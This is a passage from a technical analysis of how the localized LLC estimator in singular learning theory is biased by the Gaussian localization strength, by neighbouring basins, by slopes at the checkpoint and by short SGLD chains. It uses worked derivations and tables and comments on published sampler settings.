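V is therefore lower than the usual estimate unless every direction is either flat or far above the threshold. For any loss, λ̂ − V is also the rate at which λ̂ rises with log(nβ). On a quadratic loss, where only the ratio of γ to nβ matters, it equals the rate at which λ̂ falls with log γ. In the three-direction example at γ = 1, V is 0.494 and λ̂ is 0.541, so doubling γ should lower the estimate by roughly 0.03; the actual fall is 0.027. One set of samples can thus indicate how sensitive the estimate is to γ. A small λ̂ − V does not guarantee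 that λ̂ is close to λ(w*), because the difference is also small when curvatures lie far below the threshold.

### Directions flatter than quadratic

The threshold works differently when the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic near w*. Take x^(2k) in one dimension, where λ = 1/(2k). The loss alone would let x spread to a distance of about (nβ)^(−1/(2k)), and the Gaussian alone would let it spread to γ^(−1/2). The Gaussian stays out of the way only if its width is much the larger of the two, which means

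γ ≪ (nβ)^(1/k)

With nβ = 72,000, the right-hand side is 72,000 for x², about 270 for x⁴, 42 for x⁶ and 16 for x⁸, so more degenerate directions need a weaker Gaussian. For x⁴, the displacement identity gives a shortfall of about 0.085γ/√(nβ) when γ is small, so making nβ 100 times larger allows a Gaussian only ten times stronger for the same shortfall.

These limits can be easy to meet in practice. For the two-part loss K at nβ = 1,000, the test's γ of 0.2 would lower the estimate at the origin by only 0.002.

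The crossing u²v² is harder. For a Gaussian with its centre at the origin, Cai works out the estimate exactly. Integrating the posterior over v leaves a density for u proportional to exp(−γu²/2)/√(γ + 2nβu²), and the integral of this over u is a Bessel function. Let z = γ²/(8nβ), and let K₀ and K₁ be the modified Bessel functions of the second kind. The result is

λ̂ = ½ + z(1 − K₁(z)/K₀(z))

When z is small, this is close to

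λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577)

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. So the gap from ½ closes only with the logarithm of nβ/γ². At nβ = 10,000, bringing the estimate up to 0.49 would take a γ below 10⁻¹⁹.

The density for u shows why. It falls off like 1/|u| between about √(γ/(2nβ)) and the localization width γ^(−1/2), so each factor of ten in distance along the line v = 0 holds about the same share of the probability. By symmetry, the same is true along the line u = 0. The Gaussian cuts the arms off at the localization width. Weakening the Gaussian extends the arms by more factors of ten, so the part near the cutoff holds a smaller share of the total, but that share shrinks slowly. By the displacement identity with d = 2 and 2k = 4, the gap from ½ is γE‖w − w*‖²/4. Most of this gap comes from samples near the ends of the arms, so it also shrinks slowly.

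At nβ = 10,000 and a Gaussian width of 2 (γ = 0.25), Cai's numerical integration gives 0.4296 and the approximate formula gives 0.4295. They differ slightly because Cai's Gaussian is centred at (0.2, 0.2), while the formula assumes it is centred at the origin. The formula also predicts that increasing the width from 1 to 50 raises the estimate from 0.41 to 0.46, but Cai's simulated sweep over those widths did not show this trend.

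The table gives the estimate for three losses at nβ = 10,000, with the Gaussian centred on the minimum.

| γ | ½x² (true value 0.5) | x⁴ (true value 0.25) | u²v² (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.249 | 0.412 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.242 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| 1,000 | 0.455 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

At γ = 1,000 the estimate is 9% below the true coefficient for the quadratic and 91% below it for the quartic. The true coefficients differ by a factor of 2, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 20. Strong localization therefore exaggerates the difference between ordinary and degenerate directions and makes degenerate minima look simpler than they are. The estimates could still rank networks correctly, but they would not support a claim that one network is half as complex as another.

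When γ is very large, the estimate falls like 1/γ² for x⁴ and u²v², compared with 1/γ for a quadratic. The Hessian of x⁴ and of u²v² is zero at the origin, so the sharpness term nβ·tr(H)/(2γ) vanishes and the next-order term becomes the leading one. In a network with both kinds of direction, the quadratic ones contribute most of the estimate when γ is very large.

### A w* that is not a minimum

At a checkpoint that is not a minimum, the slope of the loss also affects the estimate. Cai works out the simplest case, a loss that is linear around w* with gradient g. The localized posterior is still a Gaussian of width γ^(−1/2), but its centre slides down the slope to −nβg/γ. The mean loss is then lower than L(w*) by nβ‖g‖²/γ, and the estimate is

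λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

A linear loss has no minimum, so there is no local learning coefficient (LLC) to estimate. The estimator still returns a negative value, and making the Gaussian localization term ten times weaker makes the estimate ten times more negative. The variance-based estimate, V, has the same magnitude but is positive, so opposite signs in the two estimates indicate a slope.

Most slopes lead down to something. Consider a single direction with curvature a and gradient g at w*, so that the minimum is a distance |g|/a away. Working through the same Gaussian integrals gives

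λ̂ = ½ nβa/(nβa + γ) − (nβ)²g² (nβa + 2γ)/(2(nβa + γ)²)

The first term is the contribution from before, and the second is the penalty for starting where the gradient is nonzero. As γ goes to zero, the penalty becomes nβg²/(2a), which is nβ times the difference between the loss at w* and the loss at the minimum. It equals ½, and cancels the first term completely, when w* is 1/√(nβa) from the minimum, which is one standard deviation of the posterior without the Gaussian. The same reasoning applies to the whole network. With nβ = 72,000, a training loss 0.001 above the basin's minimum lowers the estimate by up to 72. This error is minor if the LLC is in the tens of thousands but serious if it is 100.

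Lau and colleagues suggest a stronger Gaussian as one remedy for negative estimates. Whether that works on a slope depends on which directions the slope is in. Suppose nβ = 100 and there are two directions, one at its minimum with curvature 1 and the other with no curvature and a gradient of 0.01. At γ = 1 they contribute 0.495 and −1, for a total of about −0.5. At γ = 10 they contribute 0.45 and −0.1, for a total of 0.35. The stronger Gaussian removes most of the slope's effect but little of the curved direction's contribution, because that direction's curvature is still well above the threshold γ/nβ = 0.1.

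If the slope is in the curved direction itself, a stronger Gaussian does not prevent a negative estimate. With no Gaussian, the estimate is negative only when nβg² exceeds a. Once γ is large, the curvature and slope terms both shrink like 1/γ, and the estimate is negative whenever nβg² exceeds a/2. So when nβg² is between a/2 and a, raising γ far enough turns a positive estimate negative. With nβ = 100, a = 1 and g² = 0.0075, the estimate is 0.125 for a very weak Gaussian and −0.03 at γ = 100.

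The estimate λ̂ cannot be less than −nβ(L(w*) − L_min), where L_min is the lowest loss anywhere, because the mean loss cannot be below L_min. The linear formula ignores this limit, so it can be badly wrong. For example, Cai centres a Gaussian at (0.2, 0.2) for the loss u²v². The loss there is 0.0016 and the squared gradient is 0.000512. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, the linear formula predicts an estimate of about −205,000, with samples some 900 units away, but the lower limit is −16. Cai measures the excess loss from its true minimum of zero and gets 0.43. The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the centre instead, so it would return 0.43 − 16, or about −15.6.

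In a real network the drop can be large. Cai applied the estimator to MNIST networks before any training, when their loss was 2.30, and got an estimate of −15,513 at nβ = 10,000. The samples must therefore have had an average loss of about 0.75, below the 0.79 the same networks reached after one epoch of training.

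## When neighbouring basins enter the estimate

Within a single basin, weakening the Gaussian brings the estimate closer to λ(w*). But only the Gaussian keeps the localized posterior out of other basins, so weakening it also gives them more weight. We first consider a fixed γ and a growing dataset.

### The limit at fixed γ

Watanabe's 2012 theorem on the tempered average allows any smooth positive prior on a bounded parameter space, so a Gaussian of fixed strength changes only the terms that stay bounded as n grows. The exponent in the theorem is the RLCT of the whole parameter space. The point w* enters only through the Gaussian, which does not affect the limit.

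Suppose w* has the lowest possible loss, but a distant point with the same loss is more degenerate. At any fixed γ, the estimate converges to the distant point's exponent. If instead the lowest loss is below L(w*) by ΔL, the samples end up near the better point, and the estimate behaves like −nβΔL plus that point's exponent, so it goes to minus infinity. One of Watanabe's lemmas shows how little of the posterior remains near w*. For large n, the region where the loss exceeds the global minimum by more than n^(−r), for some r below ½, contributes less than exp(−√n) to the normalizing integral. Since ΔL is fixed, the neighbourhood of w* eventually lies in this region.

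Chen and Murfet write that the validity of the localized estimator follows from Watanabe's theorem. The theorem gives the localized average a limit, but as these two cases show, that limit need not be λ(w*). *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* makes the broader claim that it makes sense to read the estimate as an approximate LLC near any local minimum, but at a fixed γ and large n, being near a local minimum does not guarantee that the estimate approximates the LLC there.

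We cannot infer from the limit how much data it takes for another basin to affect the estimate. A million samples may be more than enough for one neighbouring basin but far too few for another.

### A rule for two basins

The nearest published result is in Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), which splits the prior into K pieces, each covering one region of parameter space. At β = 1, region k has a local free energy of nL(w_k) + λ_k log n, up to terms of order log log n, and its posterior probability is proportional to the exponential of minus this free energy. The free energy of the whole space is within log K of the smallest local free energy. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) ranks regions by the same quantity and calls the sample size at which two regions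 swap ranks the critical sample size.

Neither work includes a localizing Gaussian, and nobody seems to have published a version that does. The rule below is therefore derived from their results.

Let R be the distance from w* to the nearest point at the bottom of a neighbouring basin. Write ΔL for L(w*) minus the neighbour's lowest loss, and Δλ for λ(w*) minus the neighbour's coefficient. Each basin's share of the posterior is proportional to its integral of exp(−nβL) times the Gaussian. By the calculation in Watanabe's 2012 proof, the first part is proportional to exp(−nβL_min)(nβ)^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors when the multiplicity is above 1. The Gaussian multiplies this by 1 at w* and by exp(−γR²/2) at the neighbour. So

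log(neighbour's mass / mass at w*) ≈ nβΔL + Δλ log(nβ) − γR²/2

The neighbour holds most of the posterior when γR²/2 is smaller than nβΔL + Δλ log(nβ). Within each basin, the mean loss exceeds that basin's minimum by about λ/(nβ). If the neighbour's share of the mass is q, the estimate is therefore

λ̂ ≈ (1 − q) λ(w*) + q (λ_neighbour − nβΔL)

Both formulas assume that the Gaussian is weak enough not to distort either basin.

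For example, with a million samples, nβ ≈ 72,400 and log(nβ) ≈ 11.2. Suppose w* has a coefficient of 10, and a basin at distance 3 has the same loss and a coefficient of 6. The difference of 4 between the coefficients gives the neighbour an advantage of 4 × 11.2, or about 45, and the Gaussian's penalty is 4.5γ.

| γ | Neighbour's share of the mass | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 6.0 |
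| 10 | 44% | 8.2 |
| 20 | almost 0% | 10.0 |

The neighbour's share falls from 99% to 1% as γ goes from 8.9 to 11.0. Outside this narrow range the estimate hardly changes, so a researcher who tried only γ = 1, 2 and 5 would get 6 every time, which is the coefficient of the neighbouring solution rather than the one being studied.

The rule leaves out a constant, which can shift the crossover noticeably. Suppose both basins are quadratic valleys with curvature a in every direction the loss constrains, and the neighbour has eight more flat directions. The Gaussian limits the spread along flat directions, so the term Δλ log(nβ) becomes Δλ log(1 + a/τ), where τ = γ/(nβ) is the curvature threshold. The two basins then have equal mass at γ = 8.1 when a = 1, instead of the rule's 9.9, and at γ = 4.5 when a = 0.01.

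The number of neighbouring basins also matters, because N similar ones at about the same distance add log N to the right-hand side of the rule. A thousand of them would raise the crossover in the example from 9.9 to 11.5. Watanabe's log K term becomes negligible relative to log n as n grows because K is fixed, but a network may have vastly more basins than data points.

Some neighbouring basins are harmless. Permuting a layer's hidden units gives different weights that compute the same function, with the same loss and the same coefficient. These copies can hold most of the posterior mass without changing the average.

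Two solutions with the same population loss can have different training losses if relative finite variance fails. Suppose the difference between the log probabilities they give to a single example has a standard deviation of 0.5. Over a million examples, the difference in training loss then has a standard deviation of 0.0005. Multiplied by nβ, this is 36, almost as large as the 45 that came from the difference in λ. The equal-loss rule is therefore most reliable for solutions that compute the same function, or that all fit the training data almost perfectly.

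### Neighbours with a different loss

If the neighbour's loss is 0.01 lower and the rest of the example is unchanged, the loss difference raises the neighbour's advantage by nβΔL ≈ 724, to about 769. The localization term outweighs this advantage only if γ exceeds about 171. If γ is well below this, the estimate is 6 − 724 = −718.

The estimate changes abruptly near the crossover. The rule gives −698 at γ = 170, −198 at γ = 171, 6.8 at γ = 172 and almost 10 at γ = 173. At γ = 172 the neighbour holds only 0.4% of the mass, but its loss is so much lower that its samples still pull the estimate down by a third.

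By the same rule, ignoring the λ term, a Gaussian can offset a drop in loss of at most γR²/(2nβ), or τR²/2, at distance R. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 for runs that drift into regions of lower loss. With a million samples and R = 3, even γ = 10 offsets a drop of only 0.0006. The advice may still work, because a run can be too short to reach the other basin.

The same γ can fail at very different dataset sizes, depending on the neighbour's loss. With γ = 20, the equal-loss neighbour reaches half of the mass only at about 1.5 × 10¹¹ samples, while the neighbour whose loss is lower by 0.01 reaches half at about 61,000.

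The loss of a classifier or language model cannot go below zero, so ΔL cannot exceed the training loss at w*. With a million samples and a training loss of 0.001, nβΔL is at most 72. In the running example, a γ above 26 would then exclude any neighbour at distance 3 or more whose coefficient is at least 6. A network that has fitted its training data almost perfectly is therefore easier to isolate than a language model, whose loss stays well above zero.

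A neighbouring basin with a higher loss can also matter if nβ is small. Suppose its loss is higher by 0.01 and its coefficient is still 6. At nβ = 72,400, the higher loss lowers the log of its relative mass by 724, far more than its lower coefficient raises it, so its share is negligible for any γ. At nβ = 100, the higher loss lowers the log mass by only 1, while the λ term raises it by 18.4. The neighbour then has most of the mass whenever γ is below 3.9, and the estimate is about 7. Cullen and colleagues warn that if nβ is too small, the runs may cross between basins, so that the estimate is no longer local. They also note that a stronger γ stabilizes the runs but changes the quantity being estimated.

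The variance of the loss can reveal a mixture of basins. On a quadratic loss, the variance-based estimate V is never above the usual estimate. When the samples come from two basins, the difference between their average losses adds to the variance. In the equal-loss example at γ = 10, V is about 12.2 and the usual estimate is 8.2. With the lower neighbour at γ = 172, V is about 2,300 and the usual estimate is 6.8. A V well above the usual estimate therefore suggests a second basin, or a slope at w*. This check can detect a second basin only if the sampler visits it.

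### The range of γ that isolates one basin

To recover λ(w*), γ must be large enough to exclude the neighbouring basins but small enough not to affect the curved directions of the basin around w*. Whether such a γ exists depends on the neighbour's loss.

If the losses are equal, γ must exceed 2Δλ log(nβ)/R², which grows only like log n. The upper limits from the single-basin case, nβa for a quadratic direction with curvature a and √(nβ) for x⁴, grow much faster. With enough data, the lower limit is therefore below the upper limits, and the range between them widens as n grows. A γ proportional to log n, with a large enough constant, stays inside this range.

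If the neighbour has lower loss, γ must exceed 2nβΔL/R² to keep that basin out of the estimate. The curvature threshold τ then cannot fall below about 2ΔL/R², no matter how much data there is.

The table continues the example with R = 3 and Δλ = 4. It gives the γ at which the two basins have equal mass, which is the smallest γ that could work. It also gives what two kinds of direction at w* would contribute to the estimate at that γ if the neighbour were absent.

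| Neighbour's loss | n | Smallest γ | From curvature 0.01 (true value 0.5) | From x⁴ (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as w* | 10⁴ | 6.2 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Same as w* | 10⁶ | 9.9 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Same as w* | 10⁸ | 13.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lower by 0.01 | 10⁴ | 8.6 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Lower by 0.01 | 10⁶ | 171 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Lower by 0.01 | 10⁸ | 12,100 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

When the basins have equal losses, both contributions approach their true values. When the neighbour has a lower loss, the quadratic direction's contribution stays at 0.41, and the quartic direction's contribution moves away from its true value as the dataset grows.

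We can see why by rewriting the localized posterior as exp(−nβM(w)), where

M(w) = L(w) + (τ/2)‖w − w*‖²

Adding the Gaussian is the same as adding a quadratic bowl to the loss. If τ stays fixed while nβ grows, the samples gather at the lowest point of M. That point is w* only if

τ > 2(L(w*) − L(w))/‖w − w*‖²

for every other point w. This condition covers lower basins and ordinary downhill slopes alike. When it holds, w* is an isolated minimum of M with a curvature of at least τ in every direction, so M is regular there even if L is not. The estimate then converges to ½ Σ a_i/(a_i + τ), where the a_i are the curvatures of L at w*. Directions like x⁴ have no curvature at w*, so their contribution goes to zero. If any lower point exists, the Gaussian can therefore keep the samples at w* in the limit only by turning the estimate into a count of directions with curvature above τ.

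This limit can still be close to λ(w*) if all the relevant directions are quadratic and steep enough. A direction's curvature has to be at least 9τ for the limit to include 90% of its contribution. At the smallest usable τ, this means ½aR² is at least 9ΔL. If the loss kept rising quadratically in that direction for a distance R, it would rise by at least nine times the difference between the loss at w* and the neighbour's lower loss. In the example, that requires a curvature of at least 0.02.

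A hard ball avoids this conflict because it excludes the lower basin outright. The radius is still a choice, and a ball that is too large fails in the same way as a Gaussian that is too weak. But by the ball theorem, some fixed radius always works as n grows, whereas no fixed γ works if there is a lower basin.

### More degenerate points on the same valley floor

A more degenerate point can lie on the same valley floor as w*, with no rise in loss between them, rather than in a separate basin. For the loss u²v⁴ discussed earlier, the LLC is ½ everywhere on the line u = 0 except at the origin, where it is ¼.

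Along a valley floor, the coefficient can be lower at special points like this one than at nearby points, but not higher. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves this for the whole set of optimal parameters.

Place w* at (0, b) and centre the Gaussian on it. For a fixed v, the posterior for u is a Gaussian, so we can integrate over u exactly. What remains is a density for v proportional to

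exp(−γ(v − b)²/2) / √(γ + 2nβv⁴)

and the estimate is the average of nβv⁴/(γ + 2nβv⁴) under this density. The fraction is close to ½ when v is large and falls to zero at v = 0. The square root in the density favours small v, where the loss constrains u less and so more of the volume has low loss. When γ is small, this outweighs the pull of the Gaussian, and the samples collect near v = 0.

Integrating numerically at nβ = 72,400 gives these estimates. The true coefficient at w* is ½ for both values of b.

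| γ | w* = (0, 1) | w* = (0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

At b = 1, the two-basin rule is a reasonable guide. With R = 1, Δλ = ¼ and equal losses, it gives a crossover at γ ≈ 5.6, or about 7.7 with the constant included. Above γ = 20 the estimate is within 1% of ½, and it stays near ½ until γ approaches the tens of thousands, where the Gaussian starts to confine u as well.

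At b = 0.1, none of the strengths in the table gives an estimate above ¼. Keeping the samples near v = 0.1 requires a Gaussian much narrower than 0.1, so γ must be well above 100. But the curvature in u at this point is 2b⁴ = 0.0002, and the estimate counts this direction only if γ is well below nβ × 0.0002, which is 14. In general, a usable range of γ exists only if nβb⁶ is much larger than 1. With a million samples, nβb⁶ equals 1 at b ≈ 0.15, so points closer to the crossing than that are effectively indistinguishable from it.

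A small hard ball of radius 0.05 would not fix this at n = 10⁶. It excludes the origin, but the loss is too flat in u to confine the samples inside the ball. As the dataset grows, the ball's coefficient converges to ½ at that fixed radius, while the Gaussian's returns to ¼ at any fixed γ. Since all the minima have the same loss, a γ that grows like log n would also recover ½.

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity, have the same kind of structure. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers of local posteriors, distinguishes special optimal parameters from generic ones. It constructs the special ones to have the smallest LLC of any optimal parameter, which is the global learning coefficient. The LLC of a generic one can be larger, so the benchmark computes it with a separate formula.

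Lau and colleagues evaluated their estimator on deep linear networks at randomly chosen global minima and compared the results with the global coefficient. They did not expect the LLC to differ much between global minima, but noted that they were not certain. At a generic point, an estimate that matches the global coefficient could mean either that the local and global coefficients are nearly equal there, or that γ was too weak to keep the samples away from more degenerate points. The second is possible because the estimator returns exactly the global coefficient at fixed γ with unlimited data.

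## How short sampling chains confine the estimate

The formulas so far treat the LLC estimate as an exact average over the localized posterior. In practice, a chain of SGLD steps approximates that average, and published chains are often so short that the Gaussian barely affects them. The samples in those chains stay near w* mainly because the steps are few and small.

### The SGLD update

Lau and colleagues start the chain at w* and change the parameters at each step by

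Δw = −(ε/2) [nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + N(0, ε)

Here L_m is the average loss on a minibatch of m training examples. The first term, scaled by nβ, moves the parameters downhill on this estimate of the training loss. The term with γ pulls them back toward w*, and the pull grows with distance. N(0, ε) is random noise with variance ε in every coordinate, which stops the chain from settling at the minimum. The factor of ½ balances drift against noise, so that a long chain with exact gradients and very small steps samples from the localized posterior. In their main experiments, Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of each chain and average the minibatch losses over the rest.

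Step sizes from different papers need converting before we compare them. Cai writes the drift with a factor η and gives the noise a variance of 2η, so ε = 2η. Lau and colleagues use Cai's form in an appendix formula for checking the step size, but their pseudocode uses the update above, and the figures below follow the pseudocode. If the experiments used Cai's form, the step counts would halve and the spreads would grow by a factor of 1.4.

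### How far a chain spreads

In a flat direction, the loss contributes nothing to the drift. The Gaussian removes a fraction εγ/2 of the displacement at each step, so it takes about 2/(εγ) steps to have much effect. Until then the chain is a random walk. After T steps its variance in that direction is

(1 − exp(−εγT))/γ

When T is small, the chain's variance is approximately εT, so the chain has spread by about √(εT), whatever the value of γ. The variance reaches 1/γ, its value under the localized posterior, only when T is large.

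If the loss has curvature a in some direction, nβa + γ replaces γ in this formula, and the influence of the chain's starting point takes about 2/(ε(nβa + γ)) steps to fade. The chain therefore samples the direction properly only if a is well above 2/(εT·nβ). This second curvature threshold is higher than the first, τ = γ/(nβ), whenever T is below 2/(εγ).

On average over many chains, the direction's contribution to the estimate at step T is

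½ · nβa/(nβa + γ) · (1 − exp(−(nβa + γ)εT))

For a very small curvature and a short chain, this is about ½ nβa·εT, the same value an exact posterior would give with a Gaussian of strength 1/(εT). A short chain thus confines sampling in soft directions much as a strong Gaussian would, even if γ is tiny.

The table shows this for a direction with nβa = 100 and a chain with εT = 0.005, so 1/(εT) = 200. The direction's true contribution is 0.5.

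| γ | Exact localized posterior | End of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The estimate is less than half the true value, and it barely changes as γ goes from 0.01 to 10 because the chains are too short for the Gaussian to have much effect.

### Published settings

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the LLC to compare two ways a transformer can solve regression problems from examples in its input, one that works for any problem and one that relies on memorized problems. Their networks had 2.65 million parameters. The table compares their sampler with three from Lau and colleagues.

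| Experiment | ε | Steps | γ | Steps for the Gaussian to act | Spread of the chain | Localization width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, about 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 1 | 4 million | 0.07 | 1 |
| Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 100 million | 0.03 | 1 |
| ResNet18, varying the learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 10 million | 0.02 | 1 |
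| Regression transformers | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 0.01 | 4 million | 0.45 | 10 |

These chains are between 400 and about 3,300 times too short for the Gaussian to act in a flat direction. The factor may be larger for the transformers, because Carroll and colleagues print their update with γ/2 where Lau and colleagues have γ, which would double the steps needed from 4 million to 8 million. But the extra ½ is probably a misprint, since the printed drift also lacks its minus sign and would push the chain uphill.

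Carroll and colleagues ran eight chains for each estimate. This makes the average less noisy, but it does not extend the neighbourhood, because every chain starts at w*.

The matched radii calculated earlier for the deep linear networks, 32 for the small ones and 10,000 for the large ones, describe the exact localized posterior. The chains stay much closer to w*, and even if every direction were flat, their samples would end up only about 2.2 away for the small networks and 320 for the large ones.

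For the small deep linear networks, nβ is about 8,700. The Gaussian's curvature threshold is about 0.0001, and the chain's is about 0.05. For the transformers, with nβ = 30, the Gaussian's threshold is 0.0003 and the chain's is 0.33. In both cases the chain's threshold is higher, so it determines which directions the estimate leaves out.

The mean squared displacement in a flat coordinate can show whether a chain has run long enough for the Gaussian to limit its spread. If it has, this value is 1/γ. In the small deep linear networks, it could not have exceeded about 0.005, while 1/γ was 1. The chains on Cai's MNIST networks appear to have run long enough, since their displacement came within about 1% of what the Gaussian alone would give.

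### Do the unfinished directions matter?

Short sampling chains probably don't confine the estimate much. Moving along a flat direction doesn't change the loss, so the distance the chain travels along it doesn't affect the estimate. Most of the estimate comes from directions in which the loss curves steeply, and the chain samples those quickly. For example, with the settings for the small deep linear networks, a chain runs for 10,000 steps. In a direction with a curvature of 33, the earlier figure for a one-layer linear network, its position stops depending on its starting point after about 14 steps. An estimate can therefore be accurate even when the Gaussian has no effect on the chain, which helps explain why Lau and colleagues got good results on these networks.

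The reply depends on there being few directions between the two thresholds. The update becomes unstable once ε·nβa exceeds 4, and the ratio of this limit to the lower threshold is 2T, whatever the step size. A chain of 10,000 steps can therefore cover curvatures that differ by at most a factor of about 20,000, and in practice the range is narrower because the chain is inaccurate near both ends. Lowering ε to keep the stiffest directions stable excludes more soft directions from the estimate unless T increases to compensate.

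Researchers usually take a chain to have run long enough when its loss curve stops rising. Lau and colleagues insist that the curve be truly flat, since a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. Carroll and colleagues discarded the first 2,500 of their 4,000 steps and compared the mean over the first tenth of the remainder with the mean over its last half. The two means differed by less than 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and by less than 2% at 22. Most of the chains failed the Geweke diagnostic, a standard convergence test that compares the same two windows, but Carroll and colleagues disregarded it because they judged it too sensitive to tiny trends.

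However, a small upward trend in the estimate can add up over a longer chain. Suppose that the curvatures between the two thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase in T adds the same amount to the estimate. The two windows are centred near steps 2,575 and 3,625, a factor of only 1.4 apart. If the estimate rises by 1% between them, it would rise by about 7% for a chain ten times longer, and by almost 20% before the Gaussian stopped the growth at a few million steps. Whether real spectra look like this near the threshold has to be measured. If the spectrum has a gap there, the curve is flat because no curvatures remain to be counted.

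Carroll and colleagues also looked for a range of ε over which the estimate did not change. This check has the same weakness. With T fixed, changing ε moves the chain's threshold, so a plateau shows that few curvatures lie in the range the threshold crosses, but many may still lie below that range.

The error from short chains is worst in very degenerate directions. For a loss like x^(2k), the earlier condition γ ≪ (nβ)^(1/k) still applies, with 1/(εT) in place of γ. With the small deep linear networks' settings, 1/(εT) is 200, while (nβ)^(1/k) is 93 for x⁴ and 21 for x⁶, so the condition fails. A direction like x⁶ should contribute 1/6 to the estimate, but it contributes only about 0.016 if the chain has spread by only 0.07. In tests on deep linear networks, *From Global to Local* finds that plain SGLD consistently underestimates the coefficient at the most degenerate optimal parameters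 and is accurate at generic ones. Short chains would cause underestimates, although other causes are possible.

### Staying in a basin the posterior would leave

The rule for competing basins gives each basin's share of the equilibrium distribution. But a chain that starts at w* draws its first samples from one basin, and it may end before it reaches another.

In the earlier example of an equal-loss neighbour at distance 3, with a million samples and γ = 1, the exact estimate is 6, the neighbour's coefficient, instead of 10, the correct value for w*. Lau and colleagues' chains for networks of about 100,000 parameters also had a million samples and γ = 1, with ε = 10⁻⁷ and 50,000 steps. Such a chain spreads with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the neighbour is more than 40 standard deviations away. Even along a perfectly flat path, a random walk would need about 90 million steps to cover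 the distance. The chain would return about 10 because it is too short to reach the neighbour, not because of γ.

A barrier between the basins confines the chain further. The average time to cross it grows roughly like exp(nβ × height), so with nβ = 72,400 a barrier of 0.001 multiplies the wait by about e⁷². In the two-part loss K, the lowest pass between the line of minima and the origin has a loss of 0.0067, so even at nβ = 1,000 the density at the pass is about 1/800 of the density on the line. The exact localized posterior around (1, 0.3) with γ = 0.2 would have more than four fifths of its mass near the origin, giving an estimate of roughly 0.3. A chain too short to cross the pass often would explain why the published estimate was close to ½.

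A short chain is less confined on a slope, because it moves downhill much faster than it diffuses. Over T steps, a constant gradient g carries it a distance of about (εT/2)nβg. In the million-sample example this is 181g, so a gradient of 0.01 moves the chain by 1.8 and contributes about −1,300 to the estimate by the end of the chain. The linear formula at γ = 1 would give −524,000, so the short chain reduces the error but doesn't remove it. A short chain stays out of other basins only when no downhill path leads to them.

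Ending the chain early therefore makes the estimate more local, but the result depends on ε and T as well as γ. Two researchers who use the same γ and nβ on the same network can measure different neighbourhoods if one runs a longer chain. Too many steps can harm accuracy unless the exact localized posterior stays in the basin, although Lau and colleagues write that extra steps only waste time. Elsewhere in the same guide, they recommend smaller steps or shorter chains when a run moves into a region of lower loss, and warn that this risks exploring too little. Their other remedy, a stronger Gaussian, has little effect in a short chain. With εT = 0.005, a γ of 10 changes the spread along a flat direction by only about 1%.

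Longer chains have a further problem in deep networks. *From Global to Local* points out that the Langevin update with a fixed step size diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition holds for any such network with more than one layer. The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume slower growth and do not apply. Finite chains still recover local geometry quite well, and the paper describes what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it covers in practice, as a central open issue. The arithmetic above gives part of the answer for a quadratic basin, where the chain covers the posterior's own width in stiff directions and √(εT) in flat ones. This result does not apply to basins whose stiff directions change as the chain drifts along the flat ones.

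### Step-size error and minibatch noise

A short chain samples too narrow a neighbourhood in soft directions, while the finite step size makes the neighbourhood too wide in stiff ones. In a quadratic direction, a step size of ε multiplies the equilibrium variance by 1/(1 − ε(nβa + γ)/4). If ε(nβa + γ) is 0.4, the variance is 11% too large, and so is the direction's contribution to the estimate. The two errors have opposite signs and can cancel, so the total can be accurate even if the chain sampled both kinds of direction incorrectly.

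Minibatches also add noise. Let c be the variance of a single example's gradient in some direction. With independent minibatches, the gradient noise adds a fraction ε(nβ)²c/(4m) to the injected noise, and the equilibrium variance in that direction grows by the same fraction. If the network's predictions match the true distribution, c equals the curvature a, so the extra noise widens the neighbourhood mostly in high-curvature directions and raises the estimate.

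For Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 runs, with minibatches of 2,048 images, the fraction is about 0.0005c, so the variance along a direction with c = 100 would be 5% too large. For the small deep linear networks, with minibatches of 500, it is about 0.019c, which would be serious at c = 33. But those networks learned from synthetic outputs with no noise, so every example's gradient is zero at w* and small nearby. The accuracy of their estimates is therefore little evidence about the effect of minibatch noise on real data.

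Lau and colleagues compared minibatch SGLD with a full-gradient version on a small ReLU network and found the two equally accurate. Their sampler shuffles the data once and then cycles through the same minibatches, so the minibatch errors in one pass largely cancel. This helps in directions along which the sampler hardly moves during a pass.

Cai does not correct for the step size or the minibatch gradients, and describes the result as a property of the path the chain took. Cai does correct for noise in the loss measurements, which affects the variance-based estimate V even when the chain is perfect. At epoch 40 of the MNIST runs, this noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance, so anyone who uses V to look for a second basin has to remove it first.

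### Preconditioned samplers

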